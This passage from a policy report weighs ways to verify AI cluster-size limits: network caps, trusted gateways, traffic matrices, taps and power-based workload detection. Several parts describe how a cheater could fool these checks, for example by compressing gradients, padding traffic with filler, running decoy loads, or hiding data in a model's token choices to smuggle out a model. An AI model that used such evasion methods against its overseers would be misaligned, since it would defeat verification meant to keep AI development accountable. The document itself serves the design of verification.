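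Governments also know less about where network equipment is than about where AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. For Ethernet switches, public sales data is incomplete. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* reports that IDC stopped releasing port counts after the second quarter of 2022. The article fills the gap with estimates, which it says to treat with great caution.

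A register of high-end switches would be much shorter than a register of accelerators, since the example site's three-tier network has one switch for every 13 accelerators. The same network has six optical modules for each accelerator, so a register of modules would be six times as long as one of accelerators.

Halting production would also be harder to justify for switch chips than for accelerators. A temporary halt in accelerator production would mostly affect AI and scientific computing, while one in switch-chip production would also affect banks, hospitals, telephone companies and every other business that runs a data centre.

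### What each government could restrict

| Equipment | Major makers outside China | Major Chinese makers | Could one government restrict it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest switch chips and complete switches | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco, Arista, Celestica | Huawei, H3C | The United States, for most buyers outside China |
| Fastest adapters | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD | Huawei | The United States, for most buyers outside China |
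| Scale-up switches | Nvidia, Broadcom | Huawei | The United States, for most buyers outside China |
| High-speed optical modules | Coherent | InnoLight, Eoptolink | Neither, though each could disrupt supply |
| Gigabit switches and adapters | Many | Many | Neither |

The United States can also restrict what foreign companies sell. In 2020 it applied its export rules to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. It could do the same for high-end switch chips, but American companies would lose sales. According to PolicyRisk, deliveries to China and Hong Kong accounted for about $11.2 billion, or 17%, of Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2025, though some of those chips presumably went into products for customers elsewhere.

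Supply controls would be most useful against a country with no switch industry of its own. If the United States and China both refused to sell it uncapped switches, that country would struggle to build a large modern cluster. Supply controls would be much less useful in an agreement between the United States and China, because each can make its own switches. Each would have to let the other's inspectors monitor its factories, and even then the inspectors would miss equipment made before the agreement.

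### Open standards and the number of suppliers

Two open standards are making buyers less dependent on Nvidia by letting equipment from different companies work together. Ultra Ethernet adapts Ethernet for AI clusters, and UALink standardizes scale-up links. The first version of UALink can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, eight times as many as the permitted pod contains.

Buyers want this choice partly because equipment is scarce. Dell'Oro Group attributes Ethernet's growth to larger clusters and supply shortages, and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the companies adopting it. IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) cites analysts who expect Ethernet to reach 70–80% of switch ports in AI clusters. But the shift has not been steady. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand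 Rebound* (2026) reports that InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes much of the demand to upgrades of existing clusters.

Ethernet is now spreading to scale-up networks too. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that scale-up deployments have entered volume production. Manufacturers shipped over a million 1.6 Tb/s ports for AI clusters in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). With each port split into four, the example site would need about 12,000, so that quarter's shipments could equip around 80 such sites.

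Open standards weaken Nvidia's position more than Broadcom's or TSMC's. A new company can build a compatible switch, but it may still buy the main chip from Broadcom, which has it made at TSMC. A cluster-size cap built into that chip could therefore remain practical for some years after a cap that relied on Nvidia alone had lost much of its coverage.

A common standard could also make a cap easier to introduce. The companies that write the standard could agree on one way for devices to prove their identity and pod number, and each company could then build that method into its products. But following the standard is voluntary, so a government would still have to require the feature.

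The growing variety of accelerators strengthens the case for limits outside the chip, because such limits can apply to pods from any manufacturer. *Arista Networks Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that Arista's chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, expects large AI data centres to use accelerators from more than ten suppliers by the end of 2027.

### Why gigabit equipment is enough

The argument for supply controls depends on evaders needing equipment that few companies make. They may need it for ordinary training, but not for low-communication training. In the Llama example, a pod needs 131 GB/s (1,048 Gb/s) each way for ordinary training, but only 13.1 MB/s (about 105 Mb/s) for low-communication training. The table shows how many links of each speed a pod would need, ignoring the small overhead of packet headers.

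| Speed of each link | Links per pod for ordinary training | Links per pod for low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 3 | 1 |
| 100 Gb/s | 11 | 1 |
| 10 Gb/s | 105 | 1 |
| 1 Gb/s | 1,048 | 1 |
| 100 Mb/s | 10,480 | 2 |

Even ordinary training does not need the fastest links between pods. A ban on ports of 400 Gb/s or more would still let an owner use eleven 100 Gb/s links per pod. This would be less convenient and probably slower, because software would have to spread the gradients evenly over more cables. To make ordinary training impractical, the ban would have to include 100 Gb/s and perhaps 10 Gb/s equipment. Much of this equipment is already in use. Arista alone reports more than 150 million installed ports of all kinds, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Arista Networks Q3 2026 Earnings*.

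Low-communication training could run over office equipment. With a ring all-reduce, which nearly doubles the traffic, each of the example site's 128 pods would send about 210 Mb/s. Three 48-port gigabit switches would have enough ports for all 128 pods and the cables between the switches. Such switches often cost a few hundred dollars each. The pods could connect through their servers' management ports instead of extra adapters.

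No government could restrict this equipment without restricting ordinary computing. The chips in gigabit switches do not need advanced factories, and businesses already own enormous numbers of these switches. Faster office equipment is spreading too. IT-Online's *Higher campus switch prices drive record revenue* (2026) reports that shipments of 10 Gb/s ports drove growth in the market for campus switches, which serve offices and universities, in the third quarter of 2026. One such port could carry the updates of about 95 pods.

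Supply controls could still force an owner who cheats to use low-communication training, which needs more compute. But they could not replace inspections for extra cables at the boundary of each pod.

### A small supply of trusted gateways

Governments might do better to control the production of capped devices than the supply of uncapped ones. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate were in pods of 128, they would need about 158,000 gateways, of which the 1.12 million chips attributed to China would need 8,750. A few factories could make them all, and inspectors from both sides could watch the whole process.

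At an assumed price of $10,000 each, the 158,000 gateways would cost about $1.6 billion, less than a sixth of what buyers spent on Ethernet switches for data centres in the first quarter of 2026. Rebuilding and inspecting the networks would cost extra.

Gateways that carry 1 Mb/s do not need TSMC's newest processes or scarce high-speed optics, so their makers would mostly avoid competing with AI companies for parts. This would help because suppliers cannot meet current demand for AI network equipment. Lightwave reports that Sameh Boujelbene of Dell'Oro Group expects supply to limit the market for at least another one to two years.

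### Time to deploy

Network limits can be introduced much sooner than most other hardware measures because they work with accelerators that are already installed. Scher and Thiergart's list of measures that governments need to start early includes secure processors, trusted data centres and chip tracking, but not interconnect limits. Published time estimates for other hardware are mostly longer than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for network limits.

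| Measure | Estimated time | Source | Works with installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in network equipment | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart | Yes |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart | Yes |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart | No |
| New accelerators with a guarantee processor | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne | No |
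| Mechanisms built into new chips | 5.5–8 years | Ansari | No |

The estimate for network limits covers development but not the installation of gateways at every site, while the three estimates for new chips include the time the chips would take to become common. In the longest, which Ansari takes from earlier work, chip companies need 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. Even if installing gateways took an extra year, network limits would probably be ready well before most accelerators had a built-in cap.

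No such device appears to be on the market, but this is only weak evidence that Scher and Thiergart's estimate was too optimistic. They assumed strong political support, and no government has ordered one.

Ansari also warns that governments have limited time to use the concentration of chip manufacturing. If hardware mechanisms take eight years to develop and spread, new factories elsewhere may weaken that concentration first. This is less of a problem for network gateways, which can be ready sooner.

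Caps built into new switches would spread through normal upgrades, which are happening faster. Dell'Oro Group expects 1.6 Tb/s equipment to spread at least five times as fast as 800 Gb/s equipment did. But the old switches would still work, so inspectors would have to collect or account for them.

### Effects on ordinary customers

Customers outside AI are already paying more for network equipment. The average price of a campus switch rose by 18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. Dell'Oro Group's Siân Morgan blames component shortages caused by AI demand, and says some suppliers cannot fill all their orders. Many businesses want new switches because AI models have exposed security weaknesses in their old ones. If supply controls delayed those purchases, some businesses would keep vulnerable equipment for longer.

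ServerNews' *Рынок оборудования для оптических транспортных сетей вырос на 24 %* reports that leading suppliers of long-distance optical systems now quote delivery dates as late as 2028. Large American cloud companies can sign long-term contracts for scarce parts, but telephone and internet companies may get less than they need. A licensing system for fast optical modules could make telecoms companies wait even longer, though most of them have no AI cluster.

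The effect of controls on ordinary data centres would depend on the lowest network speed covered. According to IDC, 800 Gb/s switches made up 35.8% of revenue from data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, and 200 and 400 Gb/s switches made up another 34.1%. Controls starting at 200 Gb/s would have covered about 70% of that market by value, but still allowed the eleven 100 Gb/s links that a pod needs for ordinary training.

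Sellers could not easily separate AI customers from others. *Arista Networks Quartalszahlen* reports that Arista expects about $7 billion of its $18.5 billion revenue in 2027 to come from AI networks, so more than 60% would come from other sales. Dell'Oro Group's *Agentic AI and Inference to Supercharge Front-End Networks Growth* (2026) forecasts that AI services will also speed up growth in the networks that connect users to data centres. The same switch could carry web pages, a company's records or prompts for a chatbot.

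Limits at the pod boundary would affect far fewer people. Scher and Thiergart suggest governments could also require AI chips to be kept in data centres used only for AI, which they think would be feasible within one to two years. The caps and inspections would then apply only to AI sites. A cloud company with mixed sites would have to move some equipment, but its non-AI customers could keep their full network speed.

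A cluster-size limit might even ease the shortage if companies stopped buying large scale-out networks. The effect could be substantial, but it is hard to estimate because forecasts of AI demand change so much. In February, Dell'Oro Group forecast in *AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030* (2026) that annual switch sales for AI clusters would pass $100 billion by 2030. By July, it was forecasting almost $1 trillion over five years, an average of nearly $200 billion a year.

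## What each placement shows a verifier

Any device that can limit traffic can also record something about it. A device close to the accelerator can record more about the accelerator's work, while one farther out can show how many accelerators work together.

### What each device can record

| Place | What the device can record | What a verifier could infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
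| Accelerator | Its own calculations, memory use, power and traffic, and the chips it exchanges data with | Whether the chip is training a model or running one | Links between other chips |
| Adapter | Bytes, timing and destinations for one server | Whether the server takes part in a larger job | Scale-up traffic and other servers' traffic |
| Switch | Which machines exchange data, how much and when | The size and layout of each job | Work inside each server, and traffic on other networks |
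| Transceiver | That a link works, and how strong the light is | That two devices have a connection | Whether the link carries data or filler |
| Pod gateway | Total bytes in and out | Whether the pod stayed under the cap | Everything inside the pod |

The chip can give a verifier the fullest record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates security features inside the chip as the most transparent option, but warns of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers. Accelerators already report their power, temperature, clock speed and PCIe traffic many times a second. However, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the operator controls the software that reads these measurements.

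An adapter's log might show an 8 GB burst to another pod every ten minutes, which would suggest low-communication training. It would not show where the data went next, so a verifier would need logs from many adapters to trace data through a chain of servers. A switch already has much of this routing information because it forwards the packets. O'Gara and colleagues think that knowing which accelerators and network parts work together in a training run could help to check claims about how much computing power the run used.

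### Reading a small traffic matrix

A traffic matrix is a table of how much data each machine sends to every other. No published study appears to have tested how well a verifier could identify AI jobs from one, but an invented example shows the principle. Eight servers, each with eight accelerators, share one switch. The traffic repeats every 19 seconds, and in each cycle the switch counts these gigabytes:

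| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 | To 7 | To 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | – | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 2 | 8 | – | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 3 | 0 | 8 | – | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 | – | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 | – | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 6 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Server 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
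| Server 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Servers 1 to 6 form one connected group, so the job uses 48 accelerators. Servers 7 and 8 exchange no data with the rest. They may be idle, or each may be running its own copy of a model to serve customers.

The 8 GB flows connect servers 1, 2 and 3 in one chain and servers 4, 5 and 6 in another. Pipeline-parallel training produces this pattern because each server passes its results to the server that holds the model's next layers, and corrections flow back along the chain. Inference sends almost nothing back, so equal flows in both directions point to training.

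The 40 GB flows connect server 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6. The two servers in each pair probably hold the same layers from different copies of the model and average their gradients. When only two machines average gradients in a ring, each sends as much data as its full set of gradients. At two bytes per gradient, 40 GB means 20 billion parameters per server, or 60 billion for the whole model.

The verifier could also estimate the total training compute, which many proposed AI rules limit. Suppose the model represents each token between layers as 8,192 two-byte numbers, a common size. The 8 GB flow then corresponds to about 500,000 tokens per copy, or a million for both copies. At six operations per parameter for each token, a cycle takes about 3.6 × 10^17 operations. That is roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each accelerator, which is realistic for an H100. Multiplying the combined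 rate of all the accelerators by the length of the run gives the total.

A cheater could make the matrix misleading by compressing the gradients fivefold, which would make the model look a fifth of its size, or by adding filler traffic to imitate other patterns. The switch also can't show how the eight accelerators inside a server divide their work. The size of the connected group is harder to disguise, because machines that train together have to exchange data. They could, however, do so over another network.

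A company would object to disclosing this matrix because a competitor could learn the size of the company's next model, how its engineers divide the work, and roughly when training will finish. A military operator would have more serious concerns, because a sudden rise in activity could reveal preparations during a crisis and the matrix would show which servers a classified project depends on.

### Reporting less

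Inspectors need very little of this information to verify a cluster-size limit. A sealed device could compare its own count with the limit and report only yes or no. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites two similar systems from nuclear arms control, CIVET and TRIS. Both analyse sensitive radiation measurements from a warhead, and CIVET gives inspectors only a go or no-go result.

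At the example site, one verdict a day from each of 128 gateways would total 128 bits a day. The two sides should fix the question in advance, because a verifier that could choose a new threshold each time would need only about 20 answers to narrow a total to a millionth of its possible range. A verifier that supplied a device could also rig it to leak one bit by failing, so the system overview proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the device exceeds it.

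A "no" verdict alone doesn't explain what went wrong. The system overview therefore calls for both sides to agree on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, to determine whether the problem was an error or cheating. It does not specify the steps.

Signed totals would give inspectors more information. A gateway that ran at the full 1 Mb/s all day would report 10.8 GB in each direction, and a smaller total would show that the service was less busy. Reporting only the sum for all 128 pods would hide this detail, but one pod could then exceed its cap unnoticed while the others were quiet. A yes-or-no verdict for each pod and a total for the whole site would expose such a pod while still hiding most of the detail about how busy each one was.

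Delaying the reports protects current operations but gives a cheater more time. Reports delayed by a month could still expose a two-month training run before it finished, but not one that took three weeks. A hard cap can tolerate longer delays than an alarm.

### What encryption hides from a switch

Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their addresses, sizes or timing. If all eight servers in the example encrypted their data, the traffic matrix would look almost the same.

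To hide the pattern as well, the servers would have to send filler until every link carried the same amount at all times. This would waste a great deal of bandwidth inside a pod, but little at a 1 Mb/s exit. A gateway that always sent exactly 1 Mb/s would report the same total every day, however many customers the pod had. The prover could hide gradients in the filler, but the filler would count towards the cap like any other data.

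Some switches have to read the data they carry. Switches that use Nvidia's SHARP, for example, add up gradients during training. Each server sends its gradients to a nearby switch, which adds them together and passes the sum to a higher switch. The top switch sends the total back down. Each server sends its gradients only once, while in a large ring it would send almost twice as much data. If the servers encrypt their gradients, the switch needs the keys to add them, as in Petrie and Aarne's scheme.

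A switch with this function therefore holds far more sensitive information than one that only forwards packets. Someone who controlled it could copy the gradients and learn how the model was changing. The switch also has a list of the machines taking part, so signed firmware could report the size of the group without revealing any gradients. No published proposal appears to use SHARP in this way.

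The servers could in principle add random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so that the switch never handled the true gradients. But these numbers cancel exactly only in whole-number arithmetic, and training mostly uses rounded decimals. A simpler solution is to keep all the summing inside the pod and verify only the gateway. The prover could then use SHARP freely, and the verifier would not need access to the switches that run it.

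### Caps count traffic and taps copy it

Sarbakysh and Moskvin distinguish interconnect limits, which use only the amount and rate of traffic, from network taps, which usually collect its content. A tap system might log prompts and answers, then rerun some of the prompts on another cluster to check that the answers match. This could help detect forbidden work that fits under a bandwidth cap, such as further training of an existing model inside one pod.

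What a tap can capture depends on the network. Cankaya estimates the cost of taps on three of them, as a share of the cost of the whole data centre:

| Network | What crosses it | What taps could practically record | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the outside world | Prompts, answers and instructions for jobs | Everything | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage | Training data, and models that the servers load or save | Fingerprints of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
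| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Taps closer to the chips can capture more detail but have to handle far more data. Counting both directions, the eight H100s in a server can exchange 7.2 TB/s over NVLink, while the server's eight 400 Gb/s adapter ports can carry 0.8 TB/s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware beside the chips, but others could be added to existing equipment.

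The closest links are especially hard to tap because they use copper. A simple piece of fused glass can split the light in a fibre, but a tap on a fast copper cable has to decode the signal. Cankaya suggests changing the scale-up switch chip so that it copies samples of its traffic, or putting a signal-restoring chip in the cable. Either would need a manufacturer's help and at least a year before production could start.

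Like caps, taps need a boundary that the owner cannot bypass. Cankaya and colleagues build on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which devices record commitments to a cluster's traffic. According to the system overview, the perimeter for inference can be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators. A capped pod's sealed boundary could therefore also be used for a tap. Taps on a large training run would need a perimeter around the whole cluster, or access to its much faster internal links.

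### A gateway that reveals only fingerprints

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of a data centre gives the verifier hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data. For outgoing traffic, it works as follows:

1. The prover's and verifier's devices each choose random numbers and commit to them before revealing them. The gateway combines the two sets, so neither side controls the result.
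2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hold a secret message, using the random numbers or a fixed rule.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information.
4. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

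Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. The prover's equipment also retransmits the hashes to remove any signal hidden in their timing or light, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment has not changed the hashes. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which are pieces of glass that they can inspect.

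This is still possible when traffic is encrypted, because the gateway can hash the encrypted data and the prover can give the keys to the secure facility once they are no longer in use. Cankaya identifies one exception, where the keys stay inside a protected part of the chip that even the server's owner cannot read.

Hashes can still reveal information if each covers too little data. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary in the same wrapper and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

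The checks need only a small sample. If 0.1% of the records were false, about 3,200 random challenges would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators would require storing 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of original data a year. Disks for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. These estimates use deliberately wasteful assumptions, so a real system could need much less.

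Nobody has validated the complete design in hardware. A Python simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically runs at 100 Gb/s. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at that speed, which makes a 100 Gb/s version plausible. Even the simulation would be fast enough for a pod capped at 1 Mb/s.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, and the prover could hide a message in those choices. Rerunning the work catches most such changes, but small rounding differences between runs still allow about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Across 200,000 busy accelerators, that comes to 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained 1 TB model in under three days.

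The same gap matters much less for a cluster-size limit. At the same rate per accelerator, a pod of 128 could hide about 3.2 KB/s in its answers, and the low-communication training in Scher and Thiergart's example needs about 4,000 times as much. The gateway does not limit hidden messages in incoming prompts, but pods that train together must also send updates, so the limit on outgoing data still restricts them.

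A pod with both a tap and a tight cap may be too limited to send tokens in the format chat services commonly use, which puts each token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, roughly a hundred times the token's size. A pod that wrote 8,000 tokens a second, as in the Llama example, would send 12.8 Mb/s in this format, about 13 times the 1 Mb/s cap. It would have to send bare tokens through the gateway and let a server outside add the wrappers.

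The gateway at the edge of the data centre makes it hard to take the results of secret work out, but doesn't directly prevent the work.

### Checking the evidence in private

The secure facility has to inspect confidential data without leaking it. The system overview proposes at least three small clusters inside the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the sampled work, and the facility releases a result only if the clusters agree.

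The trusted computers can be simple and slow because a fast, untrusted accelerator can do the heavy computation. They send it the inputs but withhold the output that the prover claimed, then compare the accelerator's output with the claimed one. A compromised accelerator cannot fake a match without the claimed output.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, may eventually replace this facility. They are still slow. In work the system overview cites, one A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving only a sample of requests makes this less of an obstacle. The overview estimates that 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

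One reader of the overview objected that exact reruns would require the prover to freeze or constantly recheck its whole software system. Cankaya replied that the main inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

The other objection is that false alarms can hide cheating. Checking how someone uses a model requires judgement, and the overview suggests AI inspectors for the task. If the inspectors often raise false alarms, a cheater can stay within the normal error rate and wait for the verifier to start ignoring warnings. Counting bytes at a gateway avoids this problem because it needs no judgement about what the data means.

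### Identifying workloads from power and activity

A verifier might also try to identify training from power use or other activity readings, without copying data. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network bandwidth and processor activity. The operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone. Ansari found no systematic tests against deliberate disguise and no published false-alarm rate for detection from power alone.

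Later work in 2026 began to fill these gaps. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Rahman and Tajdari, uses readings that accelerators already provide. Their program first decides whether the work is machine learning, then whether it is training or inference. The second step uses ratios and changes over time rather than absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so an evader cannot fool the program simply by running a chip at the levels typical of inference.

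*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tests a classifier against attempts to deceive it. Its 1,610 recordings cover 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and 680 of them involve such attempts. One method mixes small LoRA updates into long periods of inference, which hides one sign of training but slows the training down.

The opposite problem is work that looks like training but isn't. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three classification methods on five such loads, including inference requests that arrived in regular waves. All three methods labelled all five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. Two of the methods also identified asynchronous training, in which groups of accelerators do not wait for one another, in only 59% and 47% of traces. This is a concern for cluster-size limits because some low-communication training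 methods, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, also avoid making groups wait.

Finer measurements only partly solve the problem. A probe that takes ten million readings a second on the accelerator's circuit board can detect when training updates the model. But a decoy can perform the same update and discard the result, so its power trace still looks like training. A state could run decoys in permitted pods until inspectors stopped trusting the alarm.

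Identifying training from power readings is also not enough to verify compliance with a cluster-size limit. Such a limit allows training inside a single pod, so even with a perfect classifier, a verifier would have to establish whether several pods were training the same model.
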